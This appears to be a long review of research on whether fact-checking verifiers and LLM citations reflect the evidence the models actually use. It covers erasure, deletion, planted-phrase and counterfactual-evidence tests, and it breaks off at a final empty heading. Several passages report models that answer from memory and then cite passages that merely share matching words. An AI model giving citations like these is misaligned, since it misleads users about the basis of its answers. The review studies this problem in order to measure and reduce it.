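Researchers can search for the highlights that maximise an erasure score. Hase and colleagues gave several methods, including established ones such as LIME, the same computing budget, and only their own search procedure consistently beat trying random highlights. It improved on the second-best method by up to 17 points for comprehensiveness and 5.4 for sufficiency. But highlights chosen for their scores will naturally score well, so those scores are no longer independent evidence of faithfulness.

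Atanasova and colleagues went further by training the verifier itself to improve three properties of its explanations. For faithfulness, the training maximised this reward:

reward = N(selected) − N(unselected) − |s − λ|

N is the number of verdicts that stay the same when the verifier reads only the selected sentences, or only the unselected ones. The last term penalises selecting a share s of the sentences that differs from a target λ. For consistency, the method hid a few random words and penalised any change in the sentences' scores. The third objective, confidence indication, required that a small added layer could predict the verifier's confidence from the maximum, minimum, mean and standard deviation of the sentence scores.

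After training for faithfulness, the model reached the same verdict from the selected sentences alone in 97.4% of FEVER cases, up from 85.1%. It still did so from the unselected sentences alone in 83.6% of cases, barely less than before. The selected sentences were therefore sufficient for the verdict more often, but not much more necessary to it. Atanasova and colleagues treat these figures as a check that the training worked, since they expected optimising for a property to improve it. Some of the gain may also come from the model's practice with incomplete inputs.

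In one example, the claim was that Zoey Deutch did not portray Rosemarie Hathaway in the film *Vampire Academy*. The original verifier predicted Refuted with 99% confidence and selected a sentence giving the actress's date of birth and profession. After the new training, it gave the same verdict with the same confidence but selected the sentence that names the role. The new selection supports the verdict much better, but the original verifier had equal confidence when its selected sentence did not mention the film, so the example does not show what either version relied on.

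The other results on FEVER were mixed. Training for faithfulness slightly reduced agreement with annotators, from an F1 of 93.9 to 93.3. When the verifier learned without annotated rationales, agreement was only 56.1, and the faithfulness objective lowered it to 51.6. The F1 for verdicts predicted from the claim alone fell from 75.6 to 73.4, which Atanasova and colleagues read as a sign that the verifier relied more on the documents. The consistency objective lowered that F1 to 68.2, but accuracy barely changed, from 75.7% to 75.6%, so the verifier could still guess the verdict from the claim about as often.

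### LIME and SHAP for whole passages

Bussotti, Baraldi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Role of Evidence in Data-Driven Fact-Checking*, applied LIME and a related method, SHAP, to whole pieces of evidence. Each piece was a sentence, a table cell or a question with its answer. Their procedure keeps the claim fixed, gives the verifier many different subsets of the evidence, and uses its outputs to estimate how much each piece contributed to the verdict:

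prediction ≈ sum of the contributions + intercept

The intercept is whatever the evidence does not account for. It includes both the claim's influence and any general leaning towards one label, so Bussotti and colleagues warn against reading it as the effect of the claim alone.

SHAP uses Shapley values, a way of dividing a shared result among the players in a game. It averages what each piece of evidence adds over all the orders in which the pieces could be added, which handles redundancy better than a single deletion. In the bridge example, suppose S4 is a spare copy of S1, and leave out the irrelevant S2 and S3. S1 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.94 if it is added first and from 0.90 to 0.95 if it follows S4, so its contribution is (0.44 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.245. S4 gets 0.205 and the intercept is 0.50. If the verifier has memorized the date, S1 gets 0.05, S4 gets 0.01 and the intercept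 is 0.89. SHAP therefore distinguishes two cases that had the same comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

The study tested two small models trained for the task, RoBERTa and GFCE (which has a built-in evidence selector), and three LLMs given only instructions, LLaMA 3.1 70B, GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The datasets were SciFact, FoolMeTwice, AVeriTeC and FEVEROUS, which extends FEVER with evidence from tables. The researchers used FEVEROUS both with and without the Not Enough Information label. They mixed irrelevant passages into the evidence and tested whether the contribution scores could separate these from the passages annotators had used. They classified each score as "useful" or "noise" using a cut-off chosen on 100 training claims.

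LIME and SHAP ran on only three of the verifiers because each explanation needs hundreds of model calls, which is impractical for commercial systems. They used 500 samples per explanation for RoBERTa and GFCE but only 100 for LLaMA, so the LLaMA results are rough. Deleting just the evidence that a language model cites needs far fewer calls.

SHAP identified useful evidence better than LIME in 69% of the comparisons. For GFCE, the two methods beat the built-in component in 13 of 15 comparisons. Overall, though, simply asking Claude which passages were useful worked best, ranking first for accuracy on four of the five dataset versions. Bussotti and colleagues caution that passages selected this way don't show what drove the verdict. The scoring has a similar limitation, since it measures agreement with annotators.

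On the two-label version of FEVEROUS, RoBERTa's Refuted verdicts depended mostly on useful evidence. For Supported verdicts, only the intercept's contribution was clearly different from zero, which suggests that the verifier predicted Supported whenever it detected no evidence against the claim. This may be partly because retrieval had found only 36% of the annotated evidence and the verifier could not abstain. On AVeriTeC, the intercept dominated for every label, for both RoBERTa and GFCE. A justification that cited retrieved evidence for those verdicts would probably have been a rationalization.

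A single passage contributed heavily to some Not Enough Information verdicts on AVeriTeC, which is odd because the label means that evidence is lacking. Bussotti and colleagues suspect that training included too few examples of this label. LLaMA seemed to spread its reliance over more passages, but the researchers treat this as a qualitative pattern because there were so few samples.

### Testing highlights against known answers

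These tests all lack an independent record of what the model used. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, constructed cases in which the model's answer shows where it came from. For example, they asked where the football club Newport County has its headquarters. The models remember the answer as Newport, but the supplied passage places the headquarters in Ankara. A model that answers Ankara must have taken it from the passage, so a good highlighting method should point to the passage.

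In four set-ups, Sun and colleagues gave the model one passage that contradicted its memory, one irrelevant passage with a tempting wrong answer, two contradicting passages with different answers, or one contradicting and one irrelevant passage. They tested five models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, on four datasets. They then calculated how much the scores of the five highest-ranked words in the passages reduced uncertainty about which source the model had used, with a perfect explanation removing all of it.

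They compared four methods. Feature ablation replaces one word at a time with an empty symbol and records the change in the answer's score. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients as the input changes gradually from empty symbols to the real text. A third method uses attention weights from the last layer. The fourth, their own MechLight, finds the attention head (a small component of the network) that most favours the model's answer over the competing one, and highlights the words that head attends to.

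With one contradicting passage, feature ablation removed about 19.8% of the uncertainty in half of the model-dataset combinations, and MechLight about 16.5%. Integrated Gradients and attention removed only around 9%. With two passages, MechLight removed 24.9% and ablation 17.9%. MechLight did best overall, but part of its lead may come from its design. It picks a different head depending on whether the model answered from the passage or from memory, which is what the highlights are supposed to reveal.

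All four methods got worse as the passages got longer. With two long passages, ablation and Integrated Gradients tended to favour the later one, while attention and MechLight tended to favour the earlier one. The bias remained when the passages were swapped, so it did not come from their content. Ablation's results also varied widely between models and datasets. Sun and colleagues suggest, much as Hase and colleagues had argued, that models respond erratically to the unfamiliar inputs created by replacing words.

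Sun and colleagues were surprised that Integrated Gradients and attention had scored well on the usual faithfulness tests. Yet they also take the success of ablation and MechLight as a sign that methods with better faithfulness scores are more useful. Sun later stressed that highlights can score well for faithfulness and still be poor indicators of what the model used. The failures of Integrated Gradients and attention are a good reason not to accept an erasure score on its own.

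"Ankara" can only have come from the passage, but "Newport" could have come from either the passage or memory, because the passage also describes the club as based in Newport, Wales. Fact-checking is harder still, because the verifier doesn't copy a verdict such as Supported from a passage, so we can't tell its source from the word alone.

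## Removing the evidence a system cites

When an LLM verifier cites sentences as evidence for its verdict, researchers can delete those sentences and run it again. If the verifier relied on them and nothing else in its input supports the claim, it should now answer Not Enough Information.

Deng and colleagues used this idea to build a test called Fact-Ablated Evaluation. Researchers delete the text that the verifier cites and look only at the new verdict, whereas in the ERASER tests a highlighting method picks the text to delete and researchers measure the change in the verdict's probability. Fact-Ablated Evaluation needs only the verifier's output, so it also works on commercial LLMs that provide nothing else.

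### Four rounds of deletion

In round 0, the verifier reads the claim with all the sentences, gives a verdict and cites some of the sentences. The researchers delete the cited sentences, and in round 1 the verifier judges the same claim from the remaining sentences. It may now cite other sentences, which the researchers delete before round 2. They stop after round 4 because accuracy has levelled off by then and verifiers often begin to cite sentence numbers that do not exist.

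The table shows the bridge claim in each round. In the middle column, the evidence includes S4, the spare sentence that also dates the opening to 1932.

| Round | Verifier that relies on the evidence | The same verifier, with S4 added | Verifier that remembers the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Supported, cites S1 | Supported, cites S1 | Supported, cites S1 |
| 1 | Not Enough Information | Supported, cites S4 | Supported, cites S3 |
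| 2 | Not Enough Information | Not Enough Information | Supported, cites S2 |
| 3 | Not Enough Information | Not Enough Information | Supported, cites nothing |
| 4 | Not Enough Information | Not Enough Information | Supported, cites nothing |

It takes a second deletion to tell whether the verifier got the date from S4 or from memory, because the two cases look the same after the first.

Three measures summarise the results for a whole test set. Let aᵣ be the share of claims that the verifier labels correctly in round r, where a label is correct if it matches the claim's original label.

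- Immediate Sensitivity = 1 − a₁ / a₀
- End-State Retention = 1 − a₄ / a₀
- Ideal Offset = 1 − (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄) / 4

High values are good for all three scores. The name End-State Retention is confusing, since a high value means the verifier kept few of its correct verdicts. If every claim in a test set matched the left-hand column, all three scores would be 100%. The middle column would give 0%, 100% and 75%, and the right-hand column would give 0% for all three.

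Ideal Offset can favor a less accurate verifier because it does not divide by the starting accuracy. Suppose two verifiers never change a verdict, so neither depends on the evidence. The one that is right on 90% of claims scores 10%, while the one that is right on 50% gets a better score of 50%.

All three measures also count a switch from Supported to Refuted as sensitivity, although a verifier that makes this switch is probably guessing. Deng and colleagues found that the highest average rate of such switches for any model and dataset was 2.98%, so nearly all the verdicts that changed had become Not Enough Information.

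### Results on FEVER

Deng and colleagues tested four LLMs without further training and two versions of Llama-3.1-8B that they trained on FEVER. All scores are percentages.

| Verifier | Starting accuracy | Immediate Sensitivity | End-State Retention | Ideal Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.08 | 43.79 | 67.85 | 62.83 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.24 | 54.91 | 78.21 | 71.27 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 83.19 | 66.95 | 95.45 | 84.98 |
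| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 80.78 | 75.15 | 98.33 | 90.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96.18 | 10.75 | 11.02 | 14.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, REAL training | 95.66 | 99.06 | 99.99 | 99.69 |

Working backwards from the formulas gives the accuracy in each round. Untrained Llama labelled 83% of the claims correctly with all the evidence, about 47% without the sentences it had cited, and about 27% after four rounds. Gemini fell from 81% to 20% and then to just over 1%. These were not leading models by the time the study appeared in 2026, so the scores are weak evidence about the best current systems.

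Accuracy before fine-tuning was a poor predictor of sensitivity. Of the four models without fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini was the most accurate and the second least sensitive, while Gemini was the least accurate and the most sensitive. Ordinary fine-tuning on claims paired with their evidence and correct labels raised Llama's accuracy by 13 points and cut its sensitivity by three quarters.

### Why a verdict can survive

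Deng and colleagues attribute the verdicts that stay the same after the cited evidence is removed largely to parametric knowledge. That is plausible for FEVER, whose claims come from Wikipedia, but there are at least three other explanations.

The remaining sentences may still support the claim, as S4 does, in which case the original citation may have been faithful. The verifier may also have used one sentence and cited another. If it took the date from S1 but cited S3, deleting S3 would not change the verdict, and the citation would be unfaithful even though the verifier did not rely on memory. Finally, the verifier may have guessed from the wording of the claim, which often works on FEVER.

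Repeated deletion should gradually remove spare copies and uncited sources, which makes the last round more informative than the first. But each round deletes only what the verifier cites. If the verifier cites nothing, or cites a sentence that does not exist, the text stays the same for the next round, so S1 could in principle remain after the last round.

To look directly for signs that the model was relying on memory, Deng and colleagues recorded its internal state just before it began to answer. They recorded it with all the evidence, after each deletion, and with only the claim and an instruction to use general knowledge. They then measured whether deleting evidence moved the state toward the one produced by general knowledge. For untrained Llama, this alignment rose as more evidence was deleted on three of the four datasets, although on SciFact the average rose only from 0.427 to 0.456.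 These results modestly support their explanation, but deleting sentences also makes the input more like one with no evidence, which could move the state in the same direction even if the model isn't recalling anything.

Human annotators can show how often the evidence left after a deletion is still sufficient. In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) deleted text from the evidence for claims that three older verifiers had all judged correctly. They removed either whole sentences or optional parts of a sentence, such as a date or an adverb, so the remaining text stayed grammatical. This avoids some of the strange inputs that deleting single words produces. Annotators were then told to ignore their own knowledge and judge whether the remaining text was sufficient.

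The researchers sampled 1,000 cases in which all three verifiers treated the shortened evidence as sufficient. Annotators judged it insufficient in 430. In another 524 the deleted text was irrelevant, and in only 46 the missing information was repeated elsewhere. Repetition was more common when a whole FEVER sentence was deleted, but it still accounted for only 20 of 200 surviving verdicts, while in 119 the remaining evidence was insufficient. These verifiers did not choose what to delete, so the proportions need not match those in the newer test, but they suggest that repeated information explains only a small part of the problem on FEVER.

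The verifiers' accuracy at detecting missing information ranged from 63% for dates to 21% for adverbial phrases. When all three classified the remaining evidence as insufficient, the annotators agreed in 972 of 1,000 cases. A changed verdict was therefore much easier to interpret than an unchanged one.

An unchanged verdict does not prove that the deleted sentence had no influence, either. If deleting S1 lowers the probability of Supported from 0.95 to 0.60, the verifier still answers Supported. Faizan and Alharthi (2026) formalize this point for question answering in *ProvenAI*. They prove that a nearly deterministic model's probabilities must shift by at least a certain amount if its answer changes after it loses a document. The reverse does not hold, because the probabilities can shift without changing the most likely answer.

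### Training on missing evidence

The last row of the FEVER results comes from REAL (Rigorous Evidence Ablation Learning), a training method that Deng and colleagues designed to make verdicts depend on evidence. It uses each training claim twice. The first copy has all the sentences, and the model learns to give the correct label and cite the right evidence. The second copy lacks that evidence, and the model learns to answer Not Enough Information and cite nothing. Training minimises the sum of two penalties:

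loss = −log P(correct label, evidence | claim, all sentences) − log P(Not Enough Information, no citation | claim, sentences without the evidence)

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.95 to the right answer for the full bridge example, but only 0.05 to Not Enough Information once S1 is removed. The penalties are the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, 0.05 and 3.00. If the second probability rises to 0.90, its penalty falls to 0.11. Ordinary fine-tuning includes only the first penalty, so it does not train the model to raise the second probability.

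The second copy should not contain any good evidence. If S4 were left in, the model would learn to answer Not Enough Information even when a sentence gives the date. Annotators on datasets such as FEVER looked for enough evidence to settle each claim, not all of it. Deng and colleagues therefore had three other LLMs search for supporting sentences, and added any that a majority chose to the annotated evidence. Without this step, Immediate Sensitivity on FEVER was still 98.82, but the model was worse at finding evidence on some other datasets. On Climate-FEVER, a set of climate claims, its F1 for choosing evidence was 41.26 instead of 66.68.

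The effect carried over to datasets that the model had not trained on. Immediate Sensitivity was 92.19 on SciFact, 95.58 on Climate-FEVER and 92.64 on Check-COVID, while untrained Llama scored between 37 and 48. REAL also raised the sensitivity of a second model, Qwen-2.5-7B, from 59.95 to 99.04 on FEVER. Accuracy was within about a point of ordinary fine-tuning on three of the datasets, but on Climate-FEVER it was almost ten points below ordinary fine-tuning, at 74.86%.

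REAL trains a model to do what the test measures, so its score of 99.06 mainly confirms that the training worked. The score of 10.75 for ordinary fine-tuning may also be a result of training. Deng and colleagues left out all claims labelled Not Enough Information, because those claims have no annotated evidence and would have required a separate document search. The ordinary model therefore had no training examples where Not Enough Information was the right answer, and may have learned not to use that label. Its accuracy barely changed between the first deletion and the fourth, which is as consistent with that explanation as with reliance on memory.

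Leaving out those claims also makes it hard to tell whether REAL has made the model too cautious. The verifier that Pavlíček and colleagues studied sometimes abstained even when the evidence was complete. When they gave the same sets of passages to ten models from eight families, more than one abstained. Greater caution might explain the lower accuracy on Climate-FEVER, where every abstention counted as an error.

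In the earlier study, Atanasova and colleagues also trained verifiers on shortened evidence, but kept the claims labelled Not Enough Information in FEVER. They used a shortened example only if two other models classified its evidence as insufficient, which guards against cases where the remaining text repeats what was removed. One verifier's F1 for recognising missing evidence rose from 59.5 to 67.2, and its F1 on the ordinary FEVER test rose slightly, from 87.2 to 87.9. These results suggest that such training need not make a verifier abstain too often, although REAL would need the same test.

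A more basic limit is that a verifier could pass the deletion test while ignoring the content of the evidence, because the test only checks whether the verdict depends on evidence being present. A model might learn to look for a sentence that mentions the bridge and its opening, answer from memory if it finds one, and abstain if it doesn't. It would score almost perfectly on the bridge claim. On FEVER, the remembered answer and the annotated evidence will usually agree, so neither REAL's training nor the deletion test would discourage this strategy. Testing the model on evidence that contradicts its memory would reveal the strategy.

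Software outside the model can also make a system look sensitive to evidence that the model does not use. In the system that Pavlíček and colleagues studied, the verifier could answer Supported from a memorized date after S1 was removed, and the validation rules could then overrule that verdict. A deletion test therefore needs to record the verifier's verdict before the rules apply.

### Citations that are correct but unused

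Wallat and colleagues added text instead of deleting it to find correct citations that a model had not used. They reasoned that if a citation shows where an answer came from, it should not move to an irrelevant document that happens to contain a few of the same words.

They tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to write answers with citations. The questions came from Natural Questions, a dataset of real questions with answers in Wikipedia. The test had three steps:

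1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites them.
2. The researchers copy a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and add it to the end of another document.
3. The model answers again with the altered document among its passages, and the researchers check whether it now cites that document for the phrase.

The phrase reappeared in 63% to 70% of the new answers. In those answers, the model cited the document to which the researchers had added the phrase 12% of the time if the document was random, 55% if the model had previously cited it for something else, and 57% if the model had considered it relevant but had not cited it. Wallat and colleagues concluded that models often answer from memory and then look for a passage with matching words.

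The statement that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness refers to a share of the cases in which the researchers planted a phrase in a relevant passage and the phrase reappeared. The model's original passages contained no planted phrases, so the figure does not mean that 57% of its ordinary citations were unused.

### A control for planted text

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test in 2026 with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and four question-answering datasets. They required exactly one citation for each sentence, then copied four consecutive words from the sentence into a passage the model had not cited. In one case, the model said Heath Ledger played the Joker and correctly cited an article about Ledger. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about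 Ledger was still available.

Their main addition was to measure how often the model would have cited the altered passage without the planted words:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | words absent)

The control made a large difference when the researchers planted words in a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence. Counting any citation of that passage, the model cited it in 79% to 90% of cases after planting, but it cited the passage every time without the planted words, because the researchers had chosen passages already in use. When they counted only citations attached to the relevant sentence, the rate attributable to the planted words was between 10.6% and 19.7%.

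The control rate for passages not cited for the sentence was zero by design, because removing the four words restored the original input. The attributable rates were 14.0% on Natural Questions, 14.8% on HAGRID and 9.1% on QAMPARI, which all use Wikipedia. Khan and Bhuyan summarise this as roughly one citation in seven, but pooling the three datasets gives 12.9%, which is closer to one in eight. The rate was 2.9% on RAGTruth, which uses other web pages.

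The control cannot explain why these rates are so much lower than 57%, because it subtracted nothing in this version of the test. The two studies used different models, prompts and ways of choosing the planted words. Wallat and colleagues also considered only answers in which the phrase reappeared, while Khan and Bhuyan kept every case. The two studies do not show how much each difference contributed.

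Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another interpretation of both results. Their prompt told the model to answer from the passages, and after planting, the altered passage did contain some of the answer's words, so a model that cites it may be following the instruction clumsily. They did not check a sample by hand to see how often this interpretation was reasonable.

Even a clear case of word matching does not show where the answer came from. The model may have learned from the article that Ledger played the Joker and then used matching words to decide where to put the citation. Conversely, a model could remember the answer and always cite the best article. Planted words would then never move the citation, and the test would detect no problem. The rate of one in seven is therefore best understood as a measure of how easily matching words can redirect a citation. It could be higher or lower than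 the share of cited articles that the model did not use to produce its answer.

### Rewarding correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan also asked whether training a model to find correct answers improves its citations. They tested Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, which other researchers had developed from the same Qwen model. All three had learned to search and answer through reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model when its final answer matches a reference.

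None of the three models did detectably better than the original model. Search-R1 differed from it by between −1.2 and +4.3 percentage points across the datasets, and ReSearch by between −1.6 and +0.8, but none of these differences was statistically significant. R-Search was worse on all four datasets, but only the 3.0-point difference on RAGTruth was significant. The study was large enough to detect a change of about seven points, so it could have missed a smaller improvement. It also gave the models fixed passages, although they had learned to run their own searches, and they might cite differently when searching for themselves.

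This agrees with the fine-tuning result on FEVER. In both studies, training rewarded correct output and did not penalize a model for reaching the right answer without using its source. Khan and Bhuyan suggest adding a penalty whenever planted words move a citation. *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead rewards a citation if removing the cited text makes the model's original response less likely and keeping only that text preserves the response. This improved citation F1 by up to 5.3 points in long-form question answering.

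### How a model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same model that Deng and colleagues had found least sensitive on FEVER. They asked it simple questions, such as the capital of Uganda, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied parts of the network's internal state from one run to the other and measured whether the model became more likely to open a citation or to end the sentence.

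The decision to cite depended heavily on whether the document and the question named the same thing. Changing the internal state at the word "Uganda" in the question could restore or prevent the citation, even though the question was identical in both runs. The state at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences. Strengthening the parts of the network involved restored more than 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on the answers.

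They suggest that the model may decide what to cite through a process that runs alongside answering, which would explain how it can cite a document correctly without using it to answer. But they did not trace how the model produced its answers, so they could not check how far the two processes overlap. They also located the citation process in only one model, using single documents.

### From question answering to fact-checking

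Wallat and colleagues studied question answering, as did Khan and Bhuyan, so their rates should not be applied to fact-checking. Even within Khan and Bhuyan's study, the rate was five times as high on HAGRID as on RAGTruth. The risk that a correct citation played no part in the answer still applies to fact-checking. Deng and colleagues' fact-checking results also suggest this risk, since untrained Llama kept more than half its accuracy without the sentences it had cited.

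Citing by matching words could be a greater problem for a verifier, because the claim already contains most of the words to match. Retrieval systems tend to return passages that share words with the claim, and S1 and S3 both name the Sydney Harbour Bridge. A verifier that had memorized the opening date could cite a passage without reading any of them closely.

Researchers would need to change the planting test before using it on a verifier. In question answering, the four words about Heath Ledger did not make a cartoon summary a good source. But in fact-checking, adding "opened in March 1932" to S2 would make it real evidence for the claim, so a verifier could correctly cite it. The planted words would have to match the justification without helping to establish the date, as "opened to traffic" would. Researchers could then also delete S1 to see whether the verdict had depended on it.

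## Supplying evidence that contradicts what the model already knows

A verifier that looks for a relevant sentence and then answers from memory can pass a deletion test but would fail a substitution test. Researchers edit S1 to give 1934 as the year the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, keep the claim that it opened in 1932, and run the verifier again. If the verdict changes to Refuted, the verifier was using the date in S1; if it stays at Supported, the verdict was based on something other than that date.

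As in a deletion test, the cause could be the model's memory, another copy of the date, or a guess from the claim's wording. Early work on FEVER focused on guessing because verifiers at the time were surprisingly good at it.

### Verdicts from half the input

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained BERT to label FEVER claims without evidence. It labeled 61.7% of them correctly, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same label. A leading system that read the evidence scored only about eight percentage points higher.

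They then searched the claims for phrases that gave the label away, scoring each phrase w against each label l:

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) × log(p(l | w) / p(l))

The logarithm is large when a phrase makes a label much more likely than usual. Multiplying by p(w, l) favours common phrases, so a phrase that happens to occur with a label in a single claim scores low. The top phrase for Refuted was "did not". Of the claims containing it, 83% had that label in the training set and 90% in a separate set. For "failed to", the figures were 88% and 96%. Annotators had made many of the false claims by negating true sentences.

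BERT might also have been recalling facts. To check, the researchers trained a simpler network on the claims twice, once with word representations learned from a large body of text and once with random ones. Accuracy was 57.3% with the learned representations and 54.1% with the random ones, so world knowledge probably contributed little.

The same shortcut appeared with real news claims. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that a model given only the claim beat one also given the accompanying text, both on LIAR-PLUS and on MultiFC, a large collection of claims from fact-checking sites.

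Hansen, Hansen and Chaves Lima (2021), in *Automatic Fake News Detection*, found that BERT scored higher on PolitiFact claims when it saw only the evidence. They used MultiFC's claims from PolitiFact and Snopes, each with the top ten Google snippets, excluding any from the site that had checked the claim. On PolitiFact claims, BERT's F1 was 0.282 from the claim alone, 0.359 from the snippets alone, and 0.292 from both. On Snopes claims the three scores were almost equal. A model that never sees the claim cannot be comparing it with the evidence. As Hansen and colleagues point out, searches for "the earth is round" and "the earth is flat" could return the same pages, so such a model would give both claims the same verdict and get one wrong.

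### Near-identical pages with opposite verdicts

One remedy is to make guessing useless. In their 2019 paper, Schuster and colleagues built a test set in which every claim and every piece of evidence appears with both verdicts. The bridge example would become four cases:

| | S1 gives 1932 | S1 gives 1934 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim: the bridge opened in 1932 | Supported | Refuted |
| Claim: the bridge opened in 1934 | Refuted | Supported |

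A verifier that uses only the claim's wording gives the same verdict across each row, and one that uses only the evidence gives the same verdict down each column. Both get half the cases right. A verifier that relies on 1932, the answer it learned in training, also scores 50%, because it answers Supported across the top row and Refuted across the bottom. A verifier has to compare the claim with the page to get all four right.

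Three verifiers trained on FEVER scored between 80.8% and 86.2% on its ordinary supported and refuted claims, but only 55.9% to 58.7% on the newly written pairs. Giving more weight during training to claims whose telltale phrase had an unexpected label raised BERT's score on these pairs only from 58.3% to 61.6%.

Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, applied the idea to training data. They used Wikipedia's edit history, because an editor who corrects a fact leaves two almost identical sentences, one of which may support a claim that the other refutes. For example, one edit changed the sales figure for Toyota's Prius cars from 4.7 million to 5.264 million, which reverses the verdict on a claim that sales were below 5 million. Their dataset, VitaminC, has more than 400,000 claim-evidence pairs, some based on edits that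 annotators invented.

A verifier trained on FEVER alone was 95.1% accurate on FEVER, but it changed its verdict for only 56% of claims when the evidence was reversed. Adding VitaminC to its training data raised that share to 86% and lowered its accuracy on FEVER by less than a percentage point.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. The verifiers were small models trained for this one task, and they learned the cues from their training examples. An LLM can check claims without training on FEVER, which makes the cues less of a concern, but it has far more parametric knowledge that it can use instead of the evidence.

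### Fake evidence against an LLM's memory

Guan, Dodge and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of LLMs in *Language Models Hallucinate, but May Excel at Fact Verification*. They asked the 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5 and an early version of ChatGPT whether statements were factual, and varied the evidence supplied. For the fake evidence, ChatGPT wrote the opposite of each true statement and a paraphrase of each false one. The table shows the percentage of FEVER claims that each model judged correctly.

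| Evidence supplied | FLAN-T5 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4 | 82.0 |
| The correct passage | 93.3 | 94.4 |
| Ten random passages | 64.8 | 61.5 |
| One fake sentence | 9.4 | 24.0 |
| The fake sentence and the correct passage | 48.1 | 58.9 |

The models usually followed the fake sentence rather than what they had learned. ChatGPT judged 82% of the claims correctly without evidence and 24% with the fake sentence. The fake sentence therefore reversed at least 58 of every 82 correct answers, or 71%, and more if some of the 24% were claims ChatGPT had got wrong without evidence. The same calculation gives at least 87% for FLAN-T5. Guan and colleagues attribute the difference to ChatGPT's stronger conviction in what it had learned.

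ChatGPT scored about 20 points lower when given random passages unrelated to the claims than when given no evidence. It may have treated the lack of support as a sign that a statement was false. In a substitution test, changing an irrelevant detail in S1 would control for such effects.

The models are old, and each sentence of the fake evidence flatly denied or restated the claim, which is more direct than real pages usually are. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence was artificial.

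### Llama's prior beliefs in HerO

A model's memory can also affect which evidence it receives. HerO, a fact-checking system built from openly available LLMs, first has a model write imaginary fact-checking articles about the claim, then searches for real text that resembles them. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (Bakke and Heggelund, 2025) studied a version that used Llama 3.1 8B throughout, using 500 real-world claims from AVeriTeC.

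They first asked Llama for verdicts without any retrieval. It answered Not Enough Evidence, AVeriTeC's name for Not Enough Information, for 47% of the claims, compared with 2.4% for the full system. Their verdicts matched on only 31.2% of claims. When Llama answered Refuted from memory, the full system agreed 81.2% of the time, but the full system refuted 66.8% of all claims, so much of that agreement would be expected by chance. Llama therefore gave a definite verdict on about half the claims from memory, and retrieval made definite verdicts far more common.

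In a second experiment, they told Llama to write articles that supported the claim, refuted it or gave a balanced view. This changed the search results considerably. For any two of these instructions, between 42% and 56% of all the documents retrieved appeared in both sets. Yet the share of claims given each verdict differed from the ordinary system's by at most four percentage points.

The verdicts may have been stable because Llama relied on its memory, but Bakke and Heggelund offer other explanations, such as that the verifier relied on a few key passages or that the different documents meant much the same thing. The overlap also makes the stability less surprising. If two sets are the same size and share 42% of their combined documents, about 59% of the documents in each set are also in the other. The totals could also hide changes that cancelled out, with some claims moving from Supported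 to Refuted and others moving the other way. Comparing the verdicts claim by claim, with the shared documents removed, would be a better test.

Llama also refused at least once to write a supporting article for 94 of the 500 claims, including the claim that 5G causes COVID-19. When instructed to refute the claims, it refused at least once for only two. Bakke and Heggelund think these refusals may bias the search against some claims, though the refusals could reflect safety training as much as Llama's beliefs. A justification based only on the retrieved pages would not mention any such bias.

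### How models use real search results

In *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) tested whether results from artificial evidence carry over to real search results. Their dataset, DRUID, pairs 1,329 claims from seven fact-checking sites with 5,490 pieces of evidence, which annotators labelled for their stance on the claim. Half of the automatically retrieved passages had no clear stance or were not enough to settle the claim, and artificial datasets usually leave such passages out.

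To measure how far evidence moves a model, they compared its probabilities for True, False and None with and without the evidence, and scaled each change by the most it could have been:

- If the probability rises: Δ = (p with evidence − p without) / (1 − p without)
- If it falls: Δ = (p with evidence − p without) / p without

Their score, ACU, ranges from −1 to 1. It adds Δ for the answer that the evidence favours, subtracts Δ for the other two answers, and divides by three. Suppose a verifier starts with probabilities of 0.80 for True, 0.10 for None and 0.10 for False, then reads that the bridge opened in 1934. If the probabilities change to 0.20, 0.10 and 0.70, ACU is (0.67 + 0.75 − 0) / 3 = 0.47. If they change only to 0.55, 0.10 and 0.35, the verifier still answers True, but ACU is 0.20. The score therefore detects evidence that weakened a verdict without changing it.

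The experiments tested Llama 3.1 8B and an older model, Pythia 6.9B. On two artificial datasets, refuting evidence often made the models less likely to reject the claim, but this rarely happened on DRUID. Supporting evidence influenced the models less on DRUID than on the artificial datasets. Experiments with invented evidence may therefore exaggerate both a model's resistance to refuting evidence and the influence of supporting evidence.

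Conflicts with the model's memory were also less common in DRUID. Llama's answer without evidence contradicted 58% of the supporting passages in DRUID, compared with 97% in an artificial dataset built around false statements. Hagström and colleagues emphasise this difference, but conflicts were still common at 58%. That figure excludes refuting passages, so it is not a rate for all evidence.

No simple property of the evidence, such as length or word overlap with the claim, explained much of how strongly the evidence influenced the models. The models responded more to refuting text from fact-checking sites. Hagström and colleagues suggest that these articles are more assertive and address the claim directly. The study did not vary one property at a time, so these findings are correlations.

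### Corrupted evidence in four languages

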